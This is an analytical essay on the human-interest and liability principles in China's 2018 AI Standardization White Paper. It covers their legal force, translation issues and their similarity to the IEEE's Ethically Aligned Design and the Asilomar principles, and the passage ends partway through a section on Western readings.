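# The Human-Interest and Liability Principles in China's 2018 AI Standardization White Paper

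## What was the 2018 white paper, and what force did its principles have?

The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2018 edition)* (人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）) is a 98-page report on AI technology, the AI industry and the technical standards the industry might need. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) compiled it in January 2018. The human-interest and liability principles fill roughly one page of it. The human-interest principle (人类利益原则) is that AI's ultimate goal should be to realise human interests. The liability principle (责任原则) is that there should be a clear system of responsibility for both developing and applying AI.

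The force of the principles depended mostly on what kind of document the white paper was. Read on their own, they could be mistaken for government policy.

### Who wrote it

CESI is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the report (CESI 2018), dates the version on CESI's website to 24 January 2018. The title page names CESI as the "compiling unit" (编写单位) and a department of the Standardization Administration of China, which manages national standards, as the "guidance unit" (指导单位).

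English-language accounts sometimes blur these roles. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) says that the Standardization Administration issued the white paper, which makes it sound more official than its title page does. CESI and its partners wrote the white paper under the agency's supervision.

Thirty organisations, including CESI, contributed to the white paper, and 21 of them were companies. These included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, as well as the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Tsinghua and Peking universities were among the academic members. No civil society group was listed. CESI did not record who drafted which part, so there is little basis for treating the ethics page as a pledge by Tencent or IBM. Still, many of the firms that any future liability rules would cover contributed to the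 document that proposed such rules.

### The plan behind it

The white paper came half a year after a much more authoritative document, *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council. The plan set a goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. China was to have its first AI technology standards, and its first ethical norms and regulations "in some areas", by 2020, and an initial set of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025.

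The State Council's plan already contained some of the white paper's ideas. It called for research on civil and criminal responsibility for AI, a system of traceability and accountability, and two tiers of supervision, one for design and one for application. The white paper's liability principle makes much the same split between development and application. It seems to have taken this from the plan, although CESI quotes the plan on standards and not on liability. The quoted passage names security, availability, interoperability and traceability as the four principles for AI standards, and does not include human interests. Traceability bears on liability because assigning blame for a decision requires tracing it.

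### Standards and law in China

Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), the Standardization Law, defines standards as technical requirements that need to be uniform across a field, whether in farming, industry, services or social programmes. The revised law took effect in the same month that the white paper came out.

National standards are either mandatory or recommended. Firms must obey mandatory standards, and may not make, sell or import products that fall short of them. The law reserves these standards for matters such as health, safety of life and property, and national security, and the State Council must approve or authorise them. Recommended standards are voluntary, and the state "encourages" firms to adopt them.

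Voluntary standards can still have legal consequences. A company must disclose which standards it follows, and it faces civil liability if its products do not meet them. Ding and colleagues add that standards written for domestic policy work rather like regulation in China, because companies can be audited against them even where nothing formally binds them. A recommended standard is therefore weaker than a law, but a firm that ignores one may be taking a real risk.

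The white paper was not a standard of any kind, so no company could declare that its products conformed to it. An inspector can test whether a fingerprint reader meets a numbered specification, but there is no such test for "AI should realise human interests". The two principles would gain force only if someone turned them into standards or legislation.

### Why a standards institute took up ethics

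CESI's main argument is that AI can develop only if the public trusts that its benefits "far outweigh the harms", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of the passages on safety, ethics and privacy. On this view, ethics is a condition for the industry's growth.

CESI's second argument is that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Nuclear technology needs large, expensive facilities that regulators can watch, whereas people with the right skills can build AI anywhere, and its spread is hard to follow. CESI concludes that, since the traditional means of control do not work, regulators have to make sure that the technology and its uses meet ethical requirements. This conclusion is a little quick, because ethical requirements also need enforcement, and the difficulty of tracing AI programs would hinder that too.

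CESI probably also had a competitive reason to include the principles, since it wanted China to help write the world's AI standards and standards bodies abroad were taking up ethical questions. It describes China as being on roughly the same starting line as other countries in AI standards, and urges it to "seize the commanding heights of standards innovation". Its survey of foreign work covers seven projects at the IEEE, the international engineering association, on subjects such as algorithmic bias and the transparency of autonomous systems, as well as a new international committee on AI standards whose planned topics included trustworthiness and "societal concerns".

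### How much of the paper is about ethics

The principles are in subsection 3.3.2, between a subsection on safety and one on privacy. Ethics comes up in a few other places, including an early passage on the requirement that AI systems serve people and not harm them. Most of the white paper covers machine learning, chips, market forecasts and lists of standards. Ten case studies from contributing companies take up 28 pages. In one, the firm Kaize describes cameras in a Chongqing shopping district that photograph passers-by and compare their faces with a police list of fugitives, drug users and people with theft records. The case study doesn't cover privacy or who is responsible for a false match.

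The core of the white paper is a proposed architecture for all of China's AI standards, in six parts:

- foundations, such as terminology and testing
- platforms and support, such as chips and cloud computing
- key technologies, such as computer vision
- products and services
- applications in particular industries
- security/ethics (安全/伦理)

CESI drew security/ethics as a column down the side of the diagram, running through the other five parts. This prominent position implies that a standard for medical AI or for home robots would have a security and ethics side. "Security" here translates 安全, which covers both safety and security. In the sentence explaining the column's purpose, however, CESI writes only that the column provides 安全 standards and supports AI's development, and does not mention ethics.

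It is again missing from the list of standards that CESI considered urgent. The Chinese text lists 31 of these, not the 23 that Ding and colleagues report.

| Part of the architecture | Urgent standards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 3 | AI terminology, reference architecture |
| Platforms and support | 6 | Chip performance, computing frameworks |
| Key technologies | 17 | Speech recognition, video identification |
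| Products | 1 | Customer-service robots |
| Applications and services | 3 | Smart-home protocols, medical imaging |
| Security | 1 | Security situational awareness |

The last row of the Chinese list is labelled only 安全, without 伦理 (ethics). Its single entry is for "situational awareness", which in computer security means monitoring systems to spot and anticipate threats. One other safety entry, a test for virtual-reality headsets, comes under key technologies. No entry concerns ethics, liability or transparency. Eight entries concern voice interaction, including a guide to evaluating smart speakers. An annex lists 200 existing and planned standards. Its ten security entries deal mostly with connected devices and cloud computing, and none of the 200 titles mentions ethics or liability.

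Ethics seems to have been on CESI's agenda, but as a low priority. CESI names "ethical design" as a subject for future standards research and warns that ethics standards tend to lag behind the technology. Its rule for setting priorities was to start with what was urgent and what was mature (急用先行、成熟先上), and ethics standards were not mature anywhere, which could explain why they were left off the urgent list. But all 31 urgent standards were still only planned, so CESI could have included transparency without having a draft, and the IEEE had already opened a project on it.

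### What CESI recommended

The last of Chapter 6's five recommendations is to improve standards, laws and policies on security, ethics and privacy. CESI advises lawmakers and regulators to consider liability and fault in developing and deploying AI, to base ethical requirements on broad public consensus, and to regulate data from the point of collection. It does not set a deadline or name a body to carry out this advice. "Safe and controllable" (安全可控), a stock phrase of Chinese technology policy, appears in a different recommendation, as a guide for research on core technologies.

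In the preface, CESI calls the white paper an "initial link" between AI technology, the industry and standardisation, promises to revise it, and says that it has kept statements of opinion to a minimum. CESI did revise it, and CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) is a translation of a later version.

CESI did not expect machines far more capable than people any time soon, so its "ultimate goal" for AI was probably not written with them in mind. It distinguishes weak AI, which performs particular functions without real understanding, from strong AI, which would think and be aware of itself. It reports little progress on strong AI and cites a forecast, credited to American private-sector experts and the US science and technology council, that strong AI will stay out of reach for at least several decades. CESI does describe one route, copying the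 physical structure of the brain, as an engineering problem that people might solve within decades. But the ethics page is about systems that already existed, such as software that learns from old university admissions records to discriminate.

### The force of the principles in 2018

The principles had no legal force. No court or regulator would have recognised a breach of them, and CESI had no power to make law. Parts of the text are openly addressed to future lawmakers and describe what "future policies and laws" should provide. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, writes in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* that CESI "recommended" its ethical considerations, which seems accurate.

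The principles did have a well-placed sponsor in CESI. Also in January 2018, the Standardization Administration approved a national group to coordinate AI standards and draft China's plans and policies in the field, and CESI became the group's secretariat. A few months later, CESI presented the white paper at an international standards meeting in Beijing. A proposal from CESI was more likely to become a standard than the same proposal from a university.

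In 2020 the Standardization Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards*, which had far more authority than the white paper. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the guidelines divide AI standards into eight parts, one of which is security and ethics. The category that CESI had sketched in 2018 was therefore part of official policy two years later. In 2018, however, it contained almost no standards, and CESI had scheduled nothing that would have turned either principle into a requirement.

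## What do the human-interest and liability principles say?

Much of the reasoning behind the two principles appears just before them, in the white paper's subsection on safety (3.3.1). According to a bookseller's author note, Guo Rui (郭锐), a legal scholar at Renmin University of China, wrote the part on safety, privacy and ethics. If so, his legal background would help explain why so much of the text is about what future laws should provide.

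CESI numbers only two principles. It places two narrower ones under the second:

1. Human-interest principle (人类利益原则)
2. Liability principle (责任原则)
   - for developing AI: transparency principle (透明度原则)
   - for applying AI: consistency of rights and responsibilities (权责一致原则)

All four have "principle" (原则) in their names, which makes them easy to miscount. MERICS, for example, lists three and leaves out transparency.

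CESI calls the principles "consensus principles" (共识原则) but cites no survey, consultation or other evidence that the public had agreed to them.

### Human interests as the ultimate goal

The first principle is a single clause stating that AI "should take the realisation of human interests as its ultimate goal" (应以实现人类利益为终极目标). It concerns AI in general, not any company or product. The word "ultimate" leaves room for more immediate goals, such as profit. A firm that sells advertising software could argue that its product ultimately serves human interests by helping people find things they want, and that would be hard to disprove.

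In Jeffrey Ding's translation for DigiChina, the ultimate goal should be "to benefit human welfare". The Chinese term for "human welfare" here is 人类利益, which he translates as "human interests" in the principle's name. "Human interests" is the closer translation. The difference matters a little because welfare usually means how well people's lives are going, whereas people may also have an interest in their privacy, or in having a say in decisions, whether or not these make them happier.

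CESI lists three things that the principle reflects:

- respect for human rights
- the greatest possible benefit to humankind and the natural environment
- lower technological risk and less harm to society

CESI does not rank the aims of the human-interest principle, although they can conflict. For example, the cameras in Chongqing that compare passers-by with a police list might reduce crime but also infringe people's rights. CESI also mentions nature without explaining whether it matters for its own sake or only because people benefit from it, which could affect whether to build a data centre that would help people but damage a wetland. The principle's name suggests that nature matters only because people benefit from it.

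Under this principle, policy and law should build a suitable social environment for AI, promote education in AI ethics and safety, and alert society to the misuse of AI. These duties are mild, and none falls on developers. CESI does not propose banning any use of AI.

The principle ends with a warning about AI systems making decisions that deviate from ethics (与伦理道德偏差的决策). Ding translates the phrase as "ethically biased decisions", which is too narrow. 偏差 can mean deviation or bias, and CESI uses it in the first sense here and in the second when it describes sex discrimination in a university's old admissions records. The warning therefore seems to cover other unethical decisions, such as deceiving a customer, though discrimination is the only example CESI gives.

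### "Most humans"

In the safety subsection, CESI explains why an AI system's goals matter. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once someone has started an AI system, it can make decisions without further instructions.
2. These decisions may have results that nobody foresaw, and designers and manufacturers may not be able to predict a product's risks accurately.
3. How the system achieves its goals depends on its initial settings.
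4. Its design goals must therefore be consistent with the interests and ethics of "most humans" (大多数人类), so that it makes relatively safe decisions even when its environment changes.

This is a sensible argument for taking care over goals, since nobody can write an instruction for every situation. But a system that learns from data can go wrong even if its designers gave it a harmless-looking goal. For example, if admissions software were built to predict which applicants a university would have accepted in the past, it would learn any discrimination in the records.

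"Most humans" is also a weaker standard than the "human interests" of the first principle. An AI system could suit most people but work badly for a minority, such as speakers of a rare language or people with an unusual disability. Respect for human rights might protect them, but CESI does not mention human rights in the safety subsection or explain how the two passages fit together. On a more charitable reading, CESI was being realistic, because no set of goals would satisfy everyone's ethics.

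It is unclear who would decide what most humans want. CESI looks to public consensus for ethical requirements, but designers choose a system's goals, and they may know little about what the public thinks. CESI acknowledges that countries regulate AI differently and that people working on the same AI technology may come from several countries. To address this, it proposes that China promote universal principles and standards. Governments and standards bodies would then presumably speak for most humans, but CESI does not explain how they would find out what those people think.

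### Responsibility and liability

The liability principle calls for a clear system of 责任 (responsibility or liability) in both the development and the application of AI. It aims to make developers, whether individuals or departments, accountable for development, and to establish a reasonable system of liability and compensation for application.

责任 can mean responsibility in a broad sense or legal liability. Ding uses "liability" for the principle itself and "responsibilities" for the narrower principle about rights. "Liability" fits well where CESI writes about compensation, but less well where it writes about developers and uses the verb 问责, to hold someone to account. A company could hold an engineer to account through discipline, without anyone going to court.

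The choice of word can also mislead readers who compare documents in English. DigiChina's 2019 translation of a set of Chinese governance principles used "responsible AI" for a phrase that contains 责任. A reader might conclude that Chinese thinking had moved from law to ethics, even though both documents use the same Chinese word.

CESI does not specify who should pay for harm, or when. In the safety subsection, it adds that developers, manufacturers or service providers, and end users should each have specific rights and obligations, so users could bear some of the cost.

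The same passage mentions "fault" (过错), which raises a problem CESI does not discuss. When liability depends on fault, people pay for harm they should have prevented, which usually means harm they could have foreseen. But CESI also argues that the makers of AI may be unable to foresee the harm it does. Lawmakers would have to choose between making firms pay for accidents that were not their fault and leaving some victims without compensation.

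### Why blame requires transparency

The liability principle includes transparency because a court or regulator cannot fairly assign blame for a decision without knowing what caused it. CESI writes that people should know how and why an AI system made a particular decision because this is crucial for assigning responsibility. For example, they need to know why a neural network produced a certain output.

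CESI conflates two kinds of knowledge here: how a system works in general, which would help engineers predict what it will do, and why it made a particular decision, which would help a court assign blame. People can have one without the other. For example, a carmaker might learn from tests that its software tends to brake too late in fog, but not why it hit a particular cyclist.

CESI also asks for transparency about where data came from, because a data set that seems sound may still contain hidden prejudice. It asks developers to pay attention to the dangers of several AI systems working together, but does not explain these dangers. One difficulty is that if two firms' systems together cause an accident, each firm can blame the other.

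The principle that "humans" (人类) should know the reasons for a decision is vague about which humans. CESI does not give a rejected applicant or an injured pedestrian a right to an explanation, so a company might satisfy the principle by explaining its decision only to a regulator.

This is hard to reconcile with CESI's own account of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In its survey of machine learning (3.1.1), CESI writes that deep learning "gives up interpretability" (放弃了可解释性) and pursues only effectiveness. It says that traditional methods, including decision trees and logistic regression, balance the two. Taken literally, the transparency principle would push firms back to these older methods wherever someone might be liable for the result. CESI probably did not intend this, since it credits deep learning with great successes in computer vision and speech recognition.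 It more likely saw transparency as something to work towards.

Later in the white paper (4.5), CESI notes that users and developers generally see AI systems as a "black box", and suggests standard descriptions of how the systems are put together to make them more transparent. CESI listed one such standard, a reference architecture, as urgent. An engineer could use it to learn what each component does, but not why a neural network rejected a particular applicant.

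Researchers can now explain some of what neural networks do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps a commercial language model took to reach particular answers. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what happened inside the model.

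### What companies may keep secret

Under the principle of consistency of rights and responsibilities, CESI wants future policies and laws to set out a bargain between firms and the state. Firms would keep reasonable records of necessary commercial data, and accept supervision of their algorithms and reasonable review of their commercial applications. In return, they could still use intellectual property rights or trade secrets to protect their "core parameters" (核心参数). The idea is that a firm's rights should come with matching responsibilities. Ding at one point calls this the principle of "equal rights and responsibility", which could be misread as meaning that everyone should have equal rights.

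The word "reasonable" (合理) appears three times in the Chinese sentence, applied to the records, the review and the firm's legal protections. CESI does not say who would judge what is reasonable.

It does not define "core parameters" either. In a neural network, the parameters are the numbers that the network learns in training, and they largely determine what it does. There are two ways to read the exception:

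- If a firm could hide its parameters from everyone, no outsider could fully examine the network, and there would be little left of the transparency principle.
- If a firm could hide them only from competitors, a regulator could still inspect them in confidence.

The wording allows either reading, but the second seems more likely, because firms mainly use trade secrets against competitors and CESI wants someone to supervise the algorithms. Even under the first reading, a regulator could learn something by testing the software from outside, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

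CESI admits that neither business nor government had fully put the principle into practice. It gives three main reasons, in terms that resemble the IEEE's guidance on AI ethics: engineers and design teams often overlook ethics, the industry is not used to considering the needs of everyone with a stake in its products, and AI companies had not balanced trade secrets against transparency. This is quite frank for a document that so many companies helped to write. But CESI does not suggest where the right balance would be, so a firm could not have used the principle to decide what to disclose.

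### The admissions example

CESI's only worked example comes under the human-interest principle. In it, a university trains machine-learning software on old admissions data to assess applications. If the earlier procedures were biased, for instance by sex, the software may worsen the bias as it repeats its calculations, whether or not anyone intended this. CESI warns that without correction the bias will exist in society "permanently" (永久), a word that Ding leaves out.

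CESI does not explain why the bias would grow rather than stay the same. One possibility is that the university retrains the software every year on its latest admissions decisions. If the software admitted too few women one year, those decisions would add to the bias against women in the next year's training data.

The human-interest principle warns about this kind of unethical decision, but it does not assign anyone the job of correcting the software.

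CESI does not apply the liability principle to this example, but suppose that the university bought the software from a company and that a woman complained about her rejection. Under the transparency principle, the company should be able to explain why the software gave her a low score and where the training data came from. Showing that the data had no column for sex would not be enough, because the software could have inferred her sex from other details, such as the name of a girls' school. Under consistency of rights and responsibilities, there should be records of other applicants' scores, which a regulator could check for a pattern. The company could still keep its network's parameters secret from competitors.

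Even with all this information, it would be unclear who should compensate her. The university's former admissions officers discriminated, the company trained its software on their decisions, and the university relied on the results. CESI offers no rule for dividing the blame among them. The company would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, though, since CESI had published a description of it.

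### Is controllability a principle?

Controllability is not one of the principles in the white paper. CESI mentions it in several other places, but the passages are about controlling different things.

| Section | What CESI writes | What this would control |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | AI must be people-oriented (以人为本) and should not harm humans, especially not purposely | How a system behaves |
| 3.3.1 | The route and speed of AI's spread are hard to control precisely | Who has the technology |
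| 3.4 | Standards should ensure that intelligent systems obey and serve human ethics | How a system behaves |
| 4.5 | Systems that directly affect human safety need standards and assessment before wide use | Which systems reach the public |
| 6 | Research on core technologies should aim at "safe and controllable" (安全可控) AI | Unclear |

The passage in 2.2 sounds the strictest, but CESI softens it by writing that AI must serve people "in ideal circumstances" (在理想情况下). The reference to purposeful harm is odd because CESI thinks no existing AI has any awareness of its own. CESI may have meant people who design AI to do harm.

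The white paper's closest thing to a mechanism for control is the "system coordinator", a role in CESI's general model of an AI system (2.3). The coordinator sets the legal and other requirements that the system must meet, and monitors and audits it for compliance. But none of these passages requires that a person be able to stop or override an AI system while it is running.

"Safe and controllable" is the hardest phrase to interpret, partly because 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security." The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that this ambiguity often blurs the line between different types of extreme risk. Sixth Tone uses AI "safety" to mean human control over AI, and "security" to cover matters such as cybersecurity and the content that AI systems produce.

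Translators have rendered 安全 differently. CSET's English version of CESI's white paper uses "safety" in the title of 3.3.1 and "security" in the title of the subsection on security/ethics standards. Ding uses both words within 3.3.1. DigiChina's 2019 translation uses "safe/secure".

In 3.3.1 "safety" is usually the better choice, because CESI is worried about decisions nobody foresaw. It is harder to tell in chapter 6. The recommendation is about breaking through bottlenecks in core technologies, so "controllable" could mean that China should control the technology, as well as that people should control AI systems.

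Controllability became a named principle in 2019, when a national expert committee on AI governance, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), included "safe and controllable" among its eight principles. CESI helped draft a 2026 guideline whose principles include "controllability and trustworthiness", according to China Daily.

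## How close are the principles to those of the IEEE and Asilomar?

Much of the white paper's ethics page closely matches a document the IEEE published 13 months earlier. The page more loosely resembles the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, several of which have no counterpart on it.

### The match with the IEEE

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is a collection of draft recommendations that more than a hundred experts wrote for people who design AI. The IEEE released Version 1 "for public discussion" on 13 December 2016 and took comments until March 2017. In the first chapter, *General Principles*, a committee set out three aims and four principles: human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness.

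| Subject | IEEE, version 1 | CESI, white paper |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | "Human Benefit" | 人类利益 (human interests or benefit) |
| First aim | "the highest ideals of human rights" | Respect for human rights |
| Second aim | "the maximum benefit to humanity and the natural environment" | The greatest possible benefit to humankind and the natural environment |
| Third aim | Fewer "risks and negative impacts" as AI evolves within "socio-technical systems" | Lower technological risk and less harm to society |
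| Misuse | "ethics education and security awareness", to alert society to misuse | Education in AI ethics and 安全 (safety or security) awareness, to alert society to misuse |
| Transparency | People can discover "how and why the system made a particular decision" | People should know how and why AI made a particular decision |
| Reason for transparency | Opacity makes it harder "to determine and allocate responsibility" | Knowing the reasons is crucial for allocating responsibility |
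| Law | Clarify liability and culpability in development and deployment, so that makers and users know their "rights and obligations" | Consider liability and fault in development and deployment, and set rights and obligations for developers, makers and users |

The three aims are the best evidence of a connection, because they come in the same order in both documents. The main difference is that the IEEE's committee put them ahead of all its principles, whereas CESI attached them to the human-interest principle.

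Some of the other matches could be coincidences. For example, the Internet Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2017) also links explanation to liability, saying that people need to know why a self-driving car acted as it did, partly "to determine liability in the case of an accident". But it is unlikely to be a coincidence that the same three aims appear in the same order, under a principle with much the same name, followed by the same pairing of ethics education with security awareness.

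The similarities also extend beyond the ethics page. The last row of the table comes from CESI's safety subsection. In the privacy subsection, as translated by DigiChina, CESI warns that AI can work out things people do not want to disclose, calls for a new definition of informed consent, and suggests an "algorithmic agent" to manage a person's data. All three ideas are in the list of issues at the front of IEEE's version 1, where the agent is called an "algorithmic guardian".

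### Which version CESI followed

The IEEE published version 2 in December 2017, weeks before the white paper. Explore AI Ethics' *IEEE* (2017) lists five general principles in that version: human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency, and awareness of misuse. "Human Benefit" is no longer among them, and the white paper has no principle on well-being.

Two smaller details also favour version 1:

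- IEEE's version 1 lists media misinterpretation of AI as an issue, and CESI warns policymakers against press hype. The outline of version 2 has no such item.
- In version 2, the IEEE wrote that AI should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control", a line quoted by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. CESI's ethics page has nothing like it.

Version 1 looks like the source, although one detail favours version 2. The outline in version 2 has "algorithmic agent or guardian", which is closer to CESI's 算法代理人 (algorithmic agent) than "guardian" alone. However, CESI could have taken "agent" from the title of an IEEE standards project that it lists elsewhere.

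### How strong is the evidence of borrowing?

CESI cites no source on the ethics page, so the case for borrowing rests on the wording and on what CESI knew. It certainly knew about the IEEE's work. In its survey of foreign standards (4.2.1), CESI describes the initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, citing a March 2017 article in an IEEE robotics magazine, and lists seven standards projects:

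- P7000, a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design
- P7001, the transparency of autonomous systems
- P7002, data privacy
- P7003, algorithmic bias
- P7004, data about children and students
- P7005, employers' data
- P7006, AI agents that manage personal data

When version 1 came out, the IEEE had approved only the first three, so someone at CESI or one of its partners had kept up with the initiative. The drafters probably borrowed from version 1, but this is undocumented, and they might have worked from a Chinese summary or another document that had copied the IEEE.

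The IEEE would probably not have minded any borrowing, since it invited organisations to adopt parts of *Ethically Aligned Design* under a Creative Commons licence, though the licence requires attribution.

If CESI did borrow the text, the English source could help resolve some of the disputes over translation. 利益 can mean "benefit" as well as "interests", so 人类利益 may simply be CESI's translation of "human benefit". In that case, the term is weak evidence that CESI preferred "interests" to "welfare". DigiChina's translation has "safety" where CESI calls for education in ethics and 安全. The IEEE's phrase is "security awareness", and its examples of misuse include hacking and manufacturers who exploit vulnerable users. "Security" may be the better translation in that sentence, though "safety" usually works better in the subsection before it.

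### What CESI left out

The IEEE tied human rights to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Geneva Conventions and four UN treaties, which cover civil and political rights and the rights of children, women and people with disabilities. CESI named no such texts. Someone applying the IEEE's version could check the cameras in Chongqing against the privacy article in the treaty on civil and political rights, whereas someone applying CESI's would first have to decide which rights count.

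The IEEE was also much clearer about who should receive an explanation. CESI writes only that "humans" should know, while the IEEE held that users, certifiers, accident investigators, people involved in a trial, and wider society would each need something different. A home robot might have a "why-did-you-do-that button" for its users, while an accident investigator would need stored sensor data, like that from an aircraft's flight recorder. The IEEE also called for standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency. CESI left this out, which is a little surprising for a standards institute.

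The IEEE wanted legislatures and courts to clarify who is responsible for AI, and wanted civil society groups, insurers, police, engineers and lawyers to help create norms where none existed. CESI's ethics page relies on future policies and laws and on public consensus, and gives courts and civil society no role.

The IEEE proposed that producers or users of autonomous systems create registers recording nine kinds of information about each system, including its intended use, training data, algorithms and the goal it optimises. CESI asks only for reasonable records of "necessary commercial data".

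Lack of space may explain some of these omissions, since CESI's principles take up about one page and the IEEE's chapter is seven pages long. But CESI could have mentioned the register and the treaties in a sentence each.

### What CESI added

CESI's main addition is the protection of trade secrets, which the IEEE's committee did not discuss in its general principles. This is not surprising, since 21 companies were among the white paper's contributors. The IEEE wanted different audiences to see different information, so the omission does not mean it expected firms to publish everything.

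Even CESI's exception letting firms keep their "core parameters" (核心参数) secret may echo the IEEE. The IEEE committee described the contents of its registers as "key, high-level parameters", meaning a system's main features. If CESI had this phrase in mind, the exception could cover a system's algorithms or its goal, and not just the numbers that a neural network learns. Firms could then hide what the IEEE wanted them to register. This reading is speculative, and it is hard to reconcile with CESI's demand that someone supervise the algorithms.

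CESI also put transparency under the liability principle, whereas the IEEE made it a separate principle. The IEEE had other reasons for wanting transparency, such as helping users trust a system and understand what it is doing. CESI mentions predicting how a system will develop, but its main reason for wanting transparency is to assign blame. On a strict reading of CESI's principle, a firm would have less reason to explain decisions for which nobody could be liable.

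### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference on beneficial AI. They cover research, ethics and longer-term issues, including superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Asilomar principle | What it asks for | Counterpart in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment (10) | Highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour fit human values "throughout their operation" | Close: design goals should fit the interests and ethics of "most humans" |
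| Failure transparency (7) | A way to find out why an AI system caused harm | Close: people should know the reasons for a particular decision |
| Responsibility (9) | Designers and builders who accept a share of moral responsibility | Partial: accountability, liability and compensation |
| Human control (16) | People choosing whether and how to delegate decisions to AI | None |
| AI arms race (18) | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | None |
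| Recursive self-improvement (22) | Strict controls on AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself | None |
| Common good (23) | Superintelligence developed for all humanity, not for one state or organisation | Partial: human interests, but nothing on superintelligence |

CESI does not mention Asilomar on its ethics page or in its survey of foreign standards. The Asilomar principles also resemble version 1 of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Both call for AI systems that are safe and secure "throughout their operational lifetime", and both list dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. So CESI could have picked up the ideas it shares with Asilomar from the IEEE, or from general discussion at the time.

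The closest counterpart is the Asilomar principle of value alignment. CESI concentrates on the goals that designers give a system at the start, while the Asilomar principle covers both goals and behaviour for as long as the system is running. It would therefore also apply to the biased admissions software.

CESI asks for more transparency than Asilomar, whose two transparency principles require an explanation only when AI causes harm or plays a part in a judicial decision. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called these two principles "much too narrow", partly because many actions of advanced AI would be too subtle for people to notice. CESI's principle is not limited to those cases, but it would not fully satisfy Hibbard because CESI does not ask firms to disclose what a system is for, as the IEEE's registers would have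 done.

CESI is weaker than Asilomar on AI in courts. The Asilomar principles call for AI involved in judicial decisions to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. CESI proposes standards for "smart courts" (智慧法庭), which would use AI to analyse the elements of a case and video of people's behaviour during trials, and deep learning to mine court data. In that passage it asks for efficiency and consistent data formats but not for explanations. CESI may have been thinking more of clerical help than of verdicts, but software that analyses the elements of a case could easily influence the verdict.

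CESI relies on well-chosen goals and clear liability. Its white paper does not include human control in the Asilomar sense, and does not discuss whether people should keep some decisions for themselves.

### Races and superintelligence

The gaps on longer-term issues are easier to explain. CESI thought strong AI was decades away, and the white paper was about standards for products that companies were already selling. The Asilomar principles are more cautious about forecasting and advise against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus. CESI would have come across these subjects in the IEEE's work too, because version 1 has chapters on autonomous weapons and on highly capable future AI. CESI seems to have taken the parts that applied to ordinary commercial products.

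The white paper and the Asilomar principles also differ in their attitude towards competition. Under one Asilomar principle, teams developing AI should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. In the white paper's preface, CESI describes developed nations as "striving for dominance" in AI and worries that China could miss its chance to lead on standards. The two positions are partly compatible, since countries can compete to write standards without lowering them. CESI also calls for international cooperation on safety rules, but it does not consider whether competition itself could make AI less safe, which is the reason for the Asilomar principle.

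### Counting shared topics

Zeng and colleagues' study of 27 sets of AI principles shows how hard it is to measure the similarity between such sets. They compared the sets by counting keywords. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as fairness and accountability, and used a language model trained on news to find words with similar meanings. A document counted as covering a topic if it contained any of that topic's words.

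The study included the Asilomar principles and version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, but not the white paper, even though the researchers worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which had contributed to the white paper. This may be because the study covered only principles set out item by item and excluded technical standards.

A search of DigiChina's translation of the ethics subsection for their original keywords finds seven of the ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Two of these are false matches, so a simple count would include two commitments that CESI did not make. "Collaboration" appears only in a warning about the dangers of AI systems working together, and the sharing topic matches only because of Ding's phrase "equal rights and responsibility".

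Zeng and colleagues were aware of this problem, noting that "race" can refer to an arms race or to ethnicity, and that people want transparency for different reasons, such as fairness or safety. They also found that governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic and non-profit groups. CESI, writing under a government agency's supervision, made accountability one of only two main principles. But the sample included only four government documents, so the white paper may not be much of an exception.

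### Do shared words mean shared values?

The overlap with the IEEE shows that CESI was willing to publish these ideas under its own name. It might also explain the term "consensus principles", since CESI may have meant a consensus among international experts.

The borrowed wording is weaker evidence about the drafters' values. Borrowing a phrase is easy when nobody has to act on it, and CESI dropped most of what would have made the IEEE's phrases easier to apply. CESI also left out the treaties, but that does not prove that the drafters rejected the rights in them.

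The differences also don't fit a simple contrast between Western universalism and Chinese particularism. Version 1 of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* states that the values to build into AI are "not universal" but depend largely on the community and the task. CESI wanted AI to follow the ethics of "most humans" and China to promote rules for the whole world. The 2019 First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* also names the Confucian and Mohist traditions alongside Aristotle and Kant, while CESI's ethics page mentions no Chinese philosopher.

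## How have Western analysts read the principles, and have those readings held up?

Western analysts have mostly discussed the two principles in passing, while writing about China's standards policy or its general approach to AI ethics. They disagree about whether CESI cared more about ethics or influence, and about how far to trust official Chinese statements on ethics.

### A proposal, according to Ding, Triolo and Sacks

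Ding and colleagues published their analysis on 20 June 2018, the same day as Ding's translation for DigiChina. They count four principles, ranking transparency and the consistency of rights and responsibilities equally with the two main principles, human interest and liability. This makes a firm's right to keep trade secrets look as important as human interests, and it hides the link between transparency and liability.

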